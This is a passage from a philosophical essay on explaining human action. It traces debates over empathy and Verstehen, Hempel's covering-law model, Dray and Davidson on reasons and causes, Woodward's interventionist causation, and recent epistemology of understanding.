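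One such case is enough to show that reliving is not always necessary, as Weber had said about Caesar. But suppose Hempel's historian wants to explain why a paranoid king had his cook executed. He may learn from a textbook of abnormal psychology that people with this disorder often believe that those around them are trying to poison them. This helps explain why the king believed it about his cook, and once the historian knows of that belief, he can easily think through for himself how it led to the execution. To do without reliving altogether, he would need a law connecting the disorder to this kind of act, and psychologists in 1942 had few such laws. The example therefore does not show that historians could easily give up reliving.

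The American philosopher Ernest Nagel argued for the same conclusion in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He was answering the sociologist Robert MacIver, who saw an essential difference between a piece of paper flying before the wind and a man flying from a hostile crowd, because the paper feels no fear and the wind no hatred. Nagel replied that we can know the man is afraid without ever having felt such fear or recreating it in ourselves. Similarly, we can know that a wire is getting hotter because its molecules are moving faster without imagining being a molecule.

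Nagel is right that an observer need not feel afraid himself to know that the man is. His comparison is less helpful in explaining how the observer finds this out. Physicists have instruments and a well-tested theory for the wire, while someone watching the man has to work from the shouts, the speed of the chase and the look on his face. The observer may apply a generalisation about people whom crowds pursue, or he may imagine the crowd behind him. Simulation theorists and theory-theorists disagree about which he does, and Nagel's example doesn't support either side. Nagel does establish that the observer needs evidence of the man's fear in either case, and that feeling afraid himself is not enough.

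### Reliving without explaining

Hempel and Oppenheim also claimed that empathy is not sufficient to explain an action, since a person may feel strong empathy with someone he has completely misjudged. They took an example from Edgar Zilsel, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist of science. Suppose enemy aircraft have bombed a town for a long time. We can imagine the people's morale breaking down as easily as we can imagine them defiantly resolving to hold out. As with Weber's conflicting motives, either outcome makes sense to us once we know it happened.

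This example is more damaging than a single misreading of the neighbour because it concerns two opposite outcomes in the same situation. A defender might reply that Zilsel tells us too little about the town. If we knew whether the people had shelters and enough food, and whether their leaders had stayed or fled, we might find one outcome much easier to imagine. That is plausible, but a historian who already knows the outcome can choose details that fit it. Such a historian could say that the shelters kept people's spirits up, or that the long nights in them led to despair.

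Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that historians could conjecture motives after the event, provided that the conjectures were testable and that suitable laws connected the motives with the action. A historian could meet the first condition without any laws, by imagining himself in several bombed towns and writing down what he expected before he looked up what had happened. If he was usually right, we would have some reason to trust his method. So Zilsel's argument is much stronger against reliving an action after we know its outcome than against using the same method to predict. We need experiments to find out whether people predict well in this way and whether their confidence indicates how accurate they are.

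Zilsel's example also helps explain why Hempel and Oppenheim distrusted the feeling of understanding. They distinguished a feeling of "empathic familiarity" from theoretical understanding, which for them meant showing that an event is a case of a general regularity. An explanation need not be familiar. Everyone has seen things fall, but fewer people know the law of gravitation that explains why they do, and most people find the theory of relativity stranger than anything it explains. Familiarity also doesn't show that an explanation is good. Some biologists had explained the behaviour of living things by a vital force, which reminds us of our own purposes. Vital forces and gravitational fields are both invisible, but physicists have laws about the strength of gravitational fields and ways to test them, while the vitalists had no such laws or tests.

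This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how familiar it feels. But someone who follows the neighbour's reasons for lighting the fire may have more than a feeling, because he can also say what the neighbour would probably have done without a hearth, or with an armful of logs already beside him. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish only between a mere feeling and a grasp of general laws, which leaves no obvious place for this ability.

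### Discovery and justification

Hempel allowed that historians often put themselves in the place of the people they study, but he denied that doing so explains what those people did. In a passage that Retz quotes from the 1942 article, he calls empathy a "heuristic device" that suggests psychological hypotheses, which the historian may then use. He was relying on a distinction between how a hypothesis comes to mind (discovery) and what gives us grounds for accepting it (justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the dream makes it neither more nor less likely.

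Neurath had made the same point more rudely in his 1931 book *Empirical Sociology*. He wrote that empathy and understanding may help a researcher, but so may a good cup of coffee, and none of these belongs among the statements of science.

The comparison with coffee is not quite fair, because coffee keeps a historian awake whatever he is working on and does not favour one hypothesis about the neighbour over another. When the historian imagines being cold and finds that he would go to the woodpile, he learns that this motive would lead at least one person to this action. That is some evidence about the neighbour if their minds work alike. Buzzoni makes a similar objection to Hempel. If a thought experiment were useful only because it put ideas into a scientist's head, a relaxing bath would do just as well. But a plausible thought experiment also points to a reason for accepting its conclusion,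 so it has some justifying force, however slight or provisional.

Buzzoni's main target is a passage in which Hempel discussed Weber's "imaginary experiment" of leaving out one motive. Hempel distinguished two kinds of imaginary experiment. In a theoretical one, the scientist deduces the result from stated principles, as when a physicist calculates how a pendulum would swing if its thread had no thickness and all its mass were at the tip. In an intuitive one, the scientist leaves many assumptions unstated and tries to picture what would happen. Hempel thought that intuitive experiments could suggest good hypotheses, as Galileo's had, but could not replace data. In the social sciences, he added, stereotypes and preconceived ideas are liable to distort the result.

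Buzzoni finds this hard to reconcile with Hempel's belief that all sciences use the same method. Preconceived ideas affect physicists too, and Hempel himself mentioned plausible imaginary experiments that people had devised to refute special relativity. Buzzoni seems right that if the danger is the same in both fields, it cannot show that imagination justifies nothing in one of them. Buzzoni also argues that justification and discovery coincide in one sense, because we test a claim such as Pythagoras's theorem by retracing the steps that first led to it. This works well for theorems, but an observer could retrace every step of his own reasoning about the neighbour, find no error, and still be wrong about the letters.

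A doctoral dissertation by Leach tries to settle the dispute by accepting part of each side's position. He accepts that a historian's empathetic judgement adds nothing to an argument's explanatory force, but he thinks it helps decide which hypotheses are rationally acceptable. On this view, Hempel was right about what an explanation is but wrong to suppose that reliving matters only before we start weighing evidence. The view fits the case of the neighbour fairly well. The observer's own reaction to the cold is a reason to take that motive more seriously than some others, but it is a weak reason, and finding a scrap of burnt letter in the grate would outweigh it.

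### Abel's maxims

Hempel also thought that anyone who explains an action relies on a generalisation, whether or not he states it. His example in 1942 was the farmers who left the Dust Bowl, the drought-stricken plains of the United States, for California. A historian may say that they left because drought and sandstorms had made their lives precarious and California seemed to offer better conditions. According to Hempel, the historian is assuming that people tend to move to places where they can live better. The historian leaves this assumption out because everyone knows it, or because it would be hard to state without exceptions. Because the generalisation is so familiar, we may use it without noticing and believe that we have simply seen the matter from the farmers' side.

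Abel applied this idea to the operation of understanding itself. He found that an observer at the window turns the falling temperature into a feeling of cold, and the fire into the aim of getting warm. The observer then joins the feeling to the aim by what Abel called a behaviour maxim, in this case that a person who feels cold will seek warmth. Nobody has tested these maxims. The observer draws them from his own experience, and the connection seems obvious to him because he has felt it himself.

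The same three steps appear in another of Abel's examples, in which fewer people in a farming district marry after a poor harvest. An observer imagines that the farmers feel anxious about their losses, supposes that they put off marrying because they fear new commitments, and links the two with the maxim that anxious people avoid such commitments. He then feels that he understands the figures. But he already knew from the records that marriages fell after poor harvests. If marriages had increased instead, he could have found another maxim, perhaps that people in trouble look for someone to share it with. Abel concluded that the operation can show only that a connection is possible, and that we need observation and statistics to learn whether it is probable.

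The analysis is persuasive, but the third step may be wrong. If Goldman is right, the observer runs his own decision-making off-line and needs no maxim about cold people, so there is no hidden generalisation to uncover. This objection matters less than it seems to, because a single simulation in one person's mind is a very small sample.

Abel's conclusion is also a little too severe. An observer who finds that he would go to the woodpile if he were cold learns more than that this response is possible. He also learns that he felt no inclination towards other possible responses, such as crying or painting the fence. If people generally respond alike to cold, his finding makes it more probable that someone else would go to the woodpile too. How much more probable depends on how alike people are in such matters, and Abel was right that the observer has to find that out by other means. People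 may respond to cold in very similar ways but differ much more in when they decide to marry.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Critics found serious faults in the covering-law model during the decades of debate that followed the 1942 article, so *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) is too harsh in describing that debate as fruitless. The best-known objection is a counterexample usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole ten metres high stands in the sun. We can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. But we can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same law. The second deduction meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet nobody thinks that the pole is ten metres high because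 of its shadow.

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, added the case of a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills. No man who takes these pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he will not. The premises are true and testable, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant. An explanation of the neighbour's fire can have the same fault. We can deduce that there is a fire in his hearth from the smoke above his chimney and the law that a smoking chimney has a fire beneath it, but the smoke, though good evidence of the fire, does not explain why it is burning.

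So derivation from laws is not sufficient for explanation, and Hempel and Oppenheim had said the same of empathy. Michael Scriven, another critic, denied that such derivation was necessary. If a man knocks over a bottle of ink with his knee, he knows why there is a stain on the carpet, even if he can't state any relevant law. Hempel and Oppenheim had held that explanations like this leave out laws that we could supply with some effort, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. That may be true of the ink as well, but the man is surer of his explanation than of any law a philosopher might supply to complete it.

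These counterexamples do not show that reliving explains anything. The obvious repair is to require that the prior conditions include the causes of the event. The height of the pole is a cause of the shadow's length, not the reverse. An observer who imagines being cold has still not shown that the cold caused this particular fire, which was Weber's point about causal adequacy. But the counterexamples do weaken the logical empiricists' position. They had offered a purely logical test of whether an account explains an event, but we also need to know what depends on what. For actions, we can often learn this from the agent's point of view. The neighbour lit the fire to be warm, and the smoke was a side effect he did not care about.

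### Were the critics attacking a caricature?

Each side has accused the other of attacking views that nobody held. In 1940 Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research, wrote that critics in the logical empiricist style would remove Dilthey's kind of knowledge from science and класs it as poetry. Vrahimis, in *Neurath's debate with Horkheimer and the critique of Verstehen*, finds this only partly correct. Neurath did call some claims about *Verstehen* poetry, but he was attacking the idea that it is a special way of knowing that cannot be analysed further and belongs only to the human sciences. He thought this idea preserved the old Christian division between heaven and earth. He admired Dilthey's studies of particular people and periods, and mainly blamed later writers, such as the economist Werner Sombart, for the metaphysics.

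Neurath's remedy was to restate claims about understanding so that observation could test them. Instead of relying on the neighbour's private sensation of cold, a sociologist would record that the neighbour reported feeling cold. Uebel (2019), in *Neurath on Verstehen*, presents Neurath as defending and using interpretive methods while warning against their abuse. If Uebel is right, the remark about coffee is a poor guide to Neurath's practice. Given his views in 1894, Dilthey would still have rejected Neurath's remedy, because it replaces a connection that the neighbour experiences with a stranger's written report.

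Hempel later conceded a different point. In 1965 he had claimed that physicists, unlike social scientists, state every factor they consider relevant, or at least make it clearly understood, so they don't need to add "all other factors being equal". By 1988 he accepted that physicists also depend on essential assumptions they do not usually state, which he called "provisos". A prediction about a compass needle, for instance, assumes that nobody is holding a strong magnet nearby. This concession removes one of his reasons for ranking explanations of human action below those of physics. The final clause of L₂, about what the neighbour wanted most, now looks like a proviso of this kind, though a physicist can usually check for nearby magnets more easily than an observer can check for competing wishes.

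The philosopher Thomas McCarthy objected that the critics had reduced *Verstehen* to something easy to dismiss. In *The Operation Called Verstehen* he took Abel as his example. Abel had treated understanding as a way of guessing at the feelings that link a cause to a response. Following philosophers such as Peter Winch and Hans-Georg Gadamer, McCarthy held that an interpreter must first grasp what the participants take their own actions to be. Abel's observer has already done some of this when he reports that his neighbour chopped wood and lit a fire. A visitor who had never seen a hearth would see a man breaking up a log and carrying the pieces indoors, and would not yet know what needed explaining.

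This is a fair criticism of Abel, and it fits Dilthey's later work on shared institutions. It is less effective against Hempel, who could agree that we have to describe an action correctly before we explain it, and then ask how we know that the description is correct. McCarthy accepted that this question applies to interpretations. He wrote that if a group follows certain rules, we can predict what its members will do when those rules apply. Suppose that people in the neighbour's village always light a fire on the eve of a certain feast, however warm it is. An observer who has understood the custom can predict a fire on the next eve. If he sees no smoke, he may have misunderstood the custom, or something may have interfered, such as a blocked chimney. But he may also be right about the custom and the neighbour may have broken it, a possibility that an astronomer does not have to consider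 when a planet fails to appear where he predicted.

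## Can an agent's reasons explain an action without a general law?

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the Canadian philosopher of history William Dray argued that historians mostly explain an action by giving the person's reasons for it, and that such explanations do not depend on covering laws. His account rests on a difference like the one between a custom, which can survive being broken, and a law of nature, which is false if it has a real exception.

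### The thing to have done

Dray first posed a dilemma for covering-law theorists in a chapter called *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*. Suppose a historian writes that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. A covering-law theorist may reply that the historian has assumed a law, such as that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests become unpopular. The historian can reject this law and still defend his claim about Louis. If the theorist weakens the law to say that such rulers usually become unpopular, the historian may accept it, but the weaker law could be true even if Louis had died popular. Dray doubted that such a law explains any single case. Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) that statistical explanations are not merely failed deductive ones, and that a law can explain an event by making it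 highly probable. That reply is weaker in this case because nobody has measured how often such rulers become unpopular.

Dray's own account begins with another passage about Louis. In the summer of 1688 the king relaxed his military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life. Trevelyan explained that Louis was annoyed with James II, who had refused his help, and expected a landing in England to start a long civil war, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. According to Dray, Trevelyan has explained the decision by reconstructing the king's calculation. We can see the withdrawal as "the thing to have done", given what Louis believed and wanted, and not merely as the thing people do on such occasions. There was no long civil war, but the explanation only requires that Louis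 expected one.

The agent need not have gone through the calculation in words. It may be one he would have given with more time, or if someone had asked him afterwards to explain himself. But the historian must be able to follow it and find it sound from the agent's point of view. If Abel's neighbour said that he lit the fire because it was Tuesday, that would explain nothing until we learned, say, that he thinks a cold hearth on a Tuesday brings bad luck.

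Dray denied that this gives historians a licence to invent. His example is Benjamin Disraeli, who in 1846 attacked Robert Peel, the leader of his own party. A historian who wants to know why reads Disraeli's letters, speeches and dispatches to find out how the problem looked to Disraeli, rather than just asking what he himself would have done in the same position. The historian starts from his own idea of what is reasonable, but he needs positive evidence for each belief, purpose or principle of Disraeli's that differs from his own. A newly discovered letter could show that Disraeli did not know something the explanation assumes he knew, and the historian would have to start again.

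On this view, Hempel answered only one of two claims about empathy. The first is that we can find out why a person acted only by putting ourselves in his position. This is a claim about method, and Hempel was entitled to reply that a method for finding hypotheses does not confirm them. The second is that we can understand why a person acted only from his position, meaning that we are not satisfied until we see what made the action appropriate. This is a claim about what counts as an explanation, and the distinction between discovery and justification does not answer it.

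Suppose the historian concludes that Disraeli attacked Peel because Peel was ruining the landed class. Dray agreed that this reason is general in one respect, since it would also be a good reason for anyone sufficiently like Disraeli in a similar enough situation. But he called the general statement a principle of action, meaning a statement of what to do in a certain type of situation. If many such people kept quiet, their silence would refute a law that such people attack. The principle could still hold, and it would still explain the conduct of those who acted on it.

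A critical essay on the book, *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), argues that Dray was so afraid of accidentally readmitting the covering-law model that he neglected his more fruitful ideas. This criticism fits his treatment of principles. He conceded that if Disraeli often acted against a principle, we would begin to doubt that he held it. Holding a principle is therefore connected in some way to behaving in a certain way, but Dray said little about the connection except that it is "peculiarly loose".

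### Hempel's missing premise

Hempel thought that this connection was exactly what the explanation lacked. He set out Dray's pattern roughly as follows:

- A faced circumstances of kind C.
- In such circumstances, the thing to do is x.
- So A did x.

The conclusion does not follow. The second premise is a norm, and at most it shows that A should have done x. If Abel's neighbour knew perfectly well that he ought to fetch wood but sat shivering until dark, both premises would still be true. Hempel's repair, which *Explaining the Explainers* quotes, was to replace the norm with two claims of fact:

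- A faced circumstances of kind C.
- A was rational.
- Everyone who is rational does x in such circumstances.
- So A did x.

In another version, Hempel wrote that a rational agent will probably do x. Either way, we have to find out by observation whether A was disposed to act rationally. In *The Concept of Rationality and the Logic of Explanation by Reasons*, a section of his 1965 book, Hempel wrote that to call an action rational is partly to judge it, the element Dray had emphasised, and partly to propose an empirical hypothesis about the reasons that led to it.

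Hempel is right about the logic, because no statement about what someone ought to do entails that he did it. Dray had something like the missing premise when he wrote that historians presume people act for sufficient reasons until contrary evidence turns up in a particular case. But he would not treat this presumption as a premise, and Hempel could fairly ask why not, since the explanation fails if the presumption is false.

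The harder question is how much the new premise contributes. The American philosopher Donald Davidson addressed it in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that if rationality is a character trait that some people have and others lack, not every explanation by reasons can depend on it. Foolish people also act for reasons, and we have to know what those reasons are before we can call them bad. Hempel might reply that a person only has to be rational about these particular beliefs and desires at this moment. But it is hard to think of a test for that other than seeing whether the person acts on them.

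Davidson had spent about three years on experiments to test whether people choose as decision theory says a rational person would, and they left him sceptical. He describes a later experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that shows the difficulty. When they offered people either $400 for certain or an even chance of $1,000, almost everyone took the $400. When the choice was between a one-in-five chance of $400 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, almost everyone preferred the chance of $1,000. Let u(400) and u(1,000) be the values a person puts on the two sums, with winning nothing valued at 0. The first choice implies that u(400) is greater than ½u(1,000). The second implies that ⅒u(1,000) is greater than ⅕u(400), and multiplying both sides by five gives the opposite, that ½u(1,000) is greater than u(400).

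So almost everyone seems to be irrational. But Tversky pointed out that missing out on a guaranteed $400 may feel worse than winning nothing, and if we count these as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Davidson concluded that we have no clear idea what would show that people do not follow the theory.

If so, a reason explanation depends little on Hempel's law about rational agents, and most of what we learn from it is about the individual. Davidson's example was President Ford, who compromised on an energy bill to please the voters. From this we learn a good deal about what to expect of Ford but almost nothing about people in general. Likewise, if we know that the neighbour wanted to be warm, we know what he would probably do if the fire went out, whatever other people do in cold rooms. Hempel came close to this view, since a heading in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* describes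 explanation by reasons as "broadly dispositional". Dray had already objected to such accounts that "disposition" is a spectator's word. Learning that a man tends to light fires does not show us what he was trying to achieve.

*Explaining the Explainers* uses the case of Thomas Becket, who changed his whole way of life when he became archbishop, to raise a different problem. People can revise or reject the rules they live by, so they sometimes do improbable things. A schema that explains an action as what one would expect of a rational agent seems to leave such actions out. Hempel could include the new office in the description of Becket's situation, but the more such details he adds, the fewer people the law applies to besides Becket.

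### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson's most influential argument, made earlier in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), counts against both schemas. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it without doing it for that reason.

Suppose that Abel's neighbour is cold and is also longing for a break from his desk. Chopping wood would serve both purposes. He has been cold since breakfast but has resolved to put up with it until he finishes his chapter. Then he gets stuck on a sentence and goes out to chop wood. An observer explains this by saying that he was cold, wanted to be warm and believed that a fire would warm the room, so chopping wood was the thing to do. All of this is true, but the observer is wrong about why he did it, because he went out to get a break from his desk.

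Dray's schema cannot reveal the mistake, because the calculation about the cold is sound. Hempel's cannot reveal it either, because a rational man who is cold and has no wood cut will probably chop some. Hempel had discussed a similar case in physics. If someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, we can deduce that it gets longer from either the heat alone or the stretching alone. He accepted both deductions as explanations of why the rod lengthened, although neither explains by how much. This is reasonable for the rod because both factors contributed, whereas the neighbour's discomfort may have contributed nothing.

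Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain sort, together with a belief that a particular action is of that sort. For example, someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will achieve this. They might still exercise for a different reason. Davidson argued that a primary reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

Many philosophers at the time, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, denied that reasons could be causes. One of their arguments was that a cause has to be distinct from its effect, whereas a reason only redescribes the action, as when we learn that a man raising his arm is signalling. Davidson replied that we often redescribe events by their causes. When we call an injury a burn, we say what caused it, but the fire is still distinct from the injury.

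They also argued that causes require laws, while we usually know why we acted without knowing any law. Davidson agreed about our ignorance but denied that it matters. We can know what caused an event without being able to state a law, as with Scriven's ink stain. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. Davidson thought some law must cover the two events, but that it might be stated in quite different terms. Similarly, he thought the law covering a desire and an action might belong to neurology or physics.

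On this view, Dray was right that a historian can explain an action without knowing a law about people like Disraeli, and Hempel was right that the explanation is causal. But Hempel also seems to have wanted whoever gives the explanation to have some idea of the law. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for restoring the causal view, which many philosophers now take to be obviously true.

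But a reason can cause the action it favours without the agent acting for that reason. Davidson imagines a man who wants to break a pot and believes that stamping on the floor will do it. He stamps and the pot stays intact, but the noise makes a bystander swear. The man swings round in annoyance and knocks the pot over. His desire and belief caused him to break it, yet he broke it by accident. Davidson said that a reason has to cause the action in the right way, but admitted that his conditions do not define what that way is. One possible answer is that the man's view of what he was doing has to guide his movements, which would bring back something like the calculation that Dray wanted the historian to follow.

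*Reasons for Action* (2011) objects that Davidson's account makes it hard to see what role the agent's own reasons play. If we ask the neighbour why he is chopping wood, he will probably mention the cold room, not a desire and a belief. Davidson could reply that a cold room moves a man to act only if he notices it and minds, so mentioning the room implies the belief and the desire. This seems right but incomplete, because the man did not weigh his own mental states when he decided.

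### Rules and practical inferences

One philosopher Davidson had in mind was Peter Winch, who argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that meaningful behaviour follows rules. A man who marks a piece of paper has voted only if there are elections and he has some idea of what they are for. Winch also held that someone can follow a rule only if he could make a mistake, so the planets, which cannot make mistakes, do not follow rules. He therefore rejected Weber's requirement that statistics should support an interpretation. Winch thought that a doubtful interpretation calls for a better one, and that statistics do not provide understanding, just as knowing how often each Chinese word occurs does not amount to understanding Chinese.

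The comparison with Chinese is persuasive for questions about what someone is doing. A stranger couldn't learn by counting fires that people in the neighbour's village light them to honour a feast. But the rule doesn't settle why a particular person acted. In Davidson's example, a driver raises his arm as he comes to a turn. The traffic rules give him a reason to raise it, but he may have raised it to wave to a friend. If the neighbour lights a fire on the eve of the feast, he conforms to the custom whether he cares about the feast or is merely cold. Winch says that if an interpretation is doubtful, we should look for a better one, but this works only if the better one uses facts that help show which reason he acted on.

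The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright was more directly concerned with the step from reasons to action. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), he proposed the practical inference as an alternative to the covering-law model in the study of human action. In its simplest form it runs:

- A intends to bring about p.
- A considers that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
- Therefore, A sets himself to do a.

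Von Wright's pattern of explanation has no premise about rational agents because he thought that intention and action are logically connected. Suppose someone says he intends to warm the room and believes he can do so only by chopping wood now, but he does not start, though nothing prevents him. We normally conclude that he did not really intend to warm the room or that he changed his mind. Von Wright added qualifications for people who forget the time or are prevented from acting.

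Von Wright also worried about a case in which a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant stands in front of him with a loaded pistol but does not shoot. The man is not paralysed, and he does not afterwards say that he gave up his plan. Insisting that he must have given it up would protect the schema from any possible counterexample. Von Wright instead said that the inference is binding only once the action has taken place and we are explaining it. This concession makes the schema useless for prediction. It also leaves the schema open to the difficulty that Zilsel raised with his bombed town, since we fit the premises to an outcome we already know.

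Von Wright's schema handles the neighbour's two reasons rather better than Dray's does. The neighbour believes that he cannot get warm without chopping wood, but he could take a break by walking round the garden, so the second premise is true only of getting warm. This result depends on a lucky feature of the example, though. If his doctor has forbidden walks and he thinks chopping is the only break available, both inferences fit. Worse, in the case where he went outdoors because of the defeated sentence, the schema selects the wrong reason. Von Wright would tell us to learn what the man intended by his chopping from what he says and does before and afterwards. We would look there, but Davidson's question is what makes one answer true, and von Wright offers no alternative to saying that one of the reasons was the one at work.

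Not everyone accepts that Davidson won this argument. In *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, Margolis (1991) finds Davidson's theory entirely untenable and credits von Wright with restoring an option that Davidson had opposed. Yet Margolis also finds it unconvincing to separate reasons from causes in some circumstances. One can therefore reject Davidson's views about laws and physical events but keep his point about "because".

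### The agent's own standpoint

The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim later defended a position closer to Dray's. In "Reasons and the First Person" (1998), he started from someone deciding what to do. Such a person weighs considerations for and against an action and does not try to predict what he will do from laws about people of his type. When he looks back, he makes sense of his action through the same considerations. Kim thought we make sense of other people's actions by extending this standpoint to them, so a reason explanation is primarily normative.

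This describes deliberation well and shows what a list of a man's desires and beliefs leaves out, but it doesn't make the agent an authority on what moved him. In Davidson's example, someone who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain but also wants him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning. A writer stuck on a sentence may prefer to think that the cold drove him from his desk. If he is wrong, anyone who deliberates again from the standpoint he remembers will repeat his error.

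Karsten Stueber, one of the main current defenders of empathy, accepts more of Hempel's case than Collingwood or Dray did. In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006) and later work, he allows that reasons explain actions causally and that generalisations help give such explanations their force. He reserves for empathy the task of recognising which thoughts could have been a person's reasons in a particular situation. A defender of re-enactment who makes these concessions has to show only that generalisations cannot do this task alone, not that history is free of causes and generalisations.

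### Causes as difference-makers

Much of the quarrel rested on an assumption that Hempel and Davidson shared with many of their opponents, that causation requires a strict law. James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, dropped this assumption in his account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An intervention is a change that affects the second factor, if at all, only through the first. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the needle's position does not cause storms.

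The relation has to hold only for some range of interventions and can break down outside it. A car's accelerator affects its speed, although no exceptionless law connects the two, since the pedal does nothing when the tank is empty. Von Wright had himself explained causes as things we could use to bring about or prevent other things. He thought this kept causes apart from reasons, but we can also change people's reasons, for example by telling them things.

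Which reason the neighbour acted on depends on what he would have done if one reason had been absent and the other had stayed the same. If he would have stayed at his desk had the room been warm, the cold made the difference. If he would have gone to the woodpile even then because of the sentence, but would have sat in the cold had the sentence come easily, he acted on his wish for a break. Either answer can be true without a law about cold people or bored writers.

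The test needs more care when either reason would have been enough. Warming the room alone would then change nothing, nor would removing only the neighbour's boredom, so neither reason seems to be a cause. With Woodward's method, we can hold one factor fixed while we vary another. If we suppose the neighbour was not bored, warming the room keeps him at his desk, so the cold counts as a cause. By the same method, so does his boredom. That is the right result if he acted for both reasons. But perhaps the cold sent him out before he had begun to think about a break, and boredom would have done so ten minutes later. We can then hold fixed that he had not yet thought of a break. Warming the room would have kept him in his chair, whereas removing the boredom would have made no difference. So the method can distinguish a reason he acted on from one he would have acted on later, provided there is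 some such fact about how he came to act.

Dray had come surprisingly close to this view. He accepted a historian's statement that low wages and high bread prices caused a strike at Newcastle in May 1816, and he took it to mean that without them the workers would have had insufficient reason to strike. Woodward would ask whether the workers would still have struck without them, which is a question about what their reasons caused rather than what their reasons supported. The answers can differ, since workers with sufficient reason to strike sometimes stay at work, and angry workers sometimes strike without it.

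The difference-making account therefore removes the part of the dispute about strict laws. A historian can claim that Disraeli's concern for the landed class caused his attack without relying on a law, known or unknown. But Hempel could still insist that the claim implies something about how Disraeli would have behaved in other circumstances, and that we need evidence for it. Woodward's account also leaves open whether we must see an action as reasonable before we have explained it. A drug that makes a man restless can make the difference to whether he chops wood without being his reason for doing so.

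Interventions are also difficult in practice, because they have to change one reason without changing the others, and this is seldom possible. A warmer room might make the neighbour more content with his desk as well as less cold, and we would not know which change kept him there. An observer who has known him for years can compare mornings when the room was cold and the writing went well with mornings when the room was warm and the writing went badly. But Disraeli attacked Peel under those circumstances only once, so a historian has to imagine Disraeli without one of his reasons and judge whether he would still have attacked. If the historian does this by simulation, he has to rely on his own mind to work out what Disraeli would have done.

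## What does understanding require beyond a correct explanation?

A schoolboy learns from a textbook that Disraeli attacked Peel in 1846 because Peel was ruining the landed class. Suppose this is correct. The boy repeats it word for word in an exam, and then his teacher asks whether Disraeli would still have attacked if Peel had found another way to keep up the landowners' incomes. The boy has a correct explanation, but he can only recite it, so he can't answer.

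Epistemologists who ask what he is missing use "understanding" in its present sense, a grasp of how things depend on one another. They disagree about whether someone like him understands a little or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Bradford Skow's example of someone who knows that a piece of litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid. Skow thinks this person does not yet understand why it turned red, since he can't say how acid has that effect. The philosopher Stephen Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows that his eyes are watering because he is chopping onions seems to understand why, even if he doesn't know what onions give off.

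Grimm seems right that the cook can do more than the schoolboy. The cook knows that his eyes would clear if he stopped chopping onions, and that carrots would not have the same effect. Neither knows a mechanism, so the difference between them must be something else.

### What would have happened otherwise

Grimm (2017), in *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, describes an eight-year-old who sees a man fill a balloon with helium and let it go, and is amazed when it rises. She wonders whether the colour, the time of day or the person who released it made the difference. After watching more balloons, she rules these out and concludes that it was the helium. Grimm thinks she now has some understanding of why the balloon rose, because she has distinguished a real dependence from spurious ones. She can say what would have happened if things had been different, for example that a balloon of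 another colour would also have risen but an empty one would not.

A person better understands why a helium balloon rises when she learns that helium is lighter than air. She can then infer that a hydrogen balloon will rise too, although she has never seen one. On Grimm's account, understanding an event better means being right about a wider range of possible situations around it.

This is also why Grimm thinks accepting a true statement is not enough. We could draw the neighbour's case as a map, with arrows from the temperature of the room to how cold he feels, from there to his fetching wood, and from the wood to the fire. Someone might believe every arrow is correct and still be unable to say what follows when one item changes. An observer who grasps the map sees that if a visitor brings in logs, the neighbour will light the fire without going out for wood. The observer may see this at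 once. Grimm points out that anyone in a café who watches a knee jog a table and coffee spill will effortlessly identify the jog as the cause, rather than the music on the radio.

The moral philosopher Alison Hills calls the missing ability "cognitive control". She imagines someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. If he understood, Hills wrote in a 2016 paper, he could follow someone else's explanation, put it in his own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar but not identical cases. For instance, he could say whether the same reason supports giving to a rich opera house.

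Some of Hills's abilities are better evidence of understanding than others. The schoolboy could probably put the textbook's sentence in his own words and still have nothing to tell his teacher, but he could not fake his way through a similar but different case. Her example also involves a kind of dependence that the balloon example does not. Our duty to the needy is a reason why giving is right, but it does not cause giving to be right, and nobody can intervene on that duty as one might empty a balloon. Grimm doubts that Hills would accept his account, which he takes from Woodward's work on causes.

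### Seeing where a theory leads

Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, studies how scientists use theories to understand. He calls a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. In a 2005 paper, de Regt and Dennis Dieks illustrated this with the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas consists of moving molecules and its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of its container. Heating a gas in a closed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. We can see this without solving an equation. A student who can only put numbers into a formula will get a more exact answer, but he may not notice when he has entered a wrong number.

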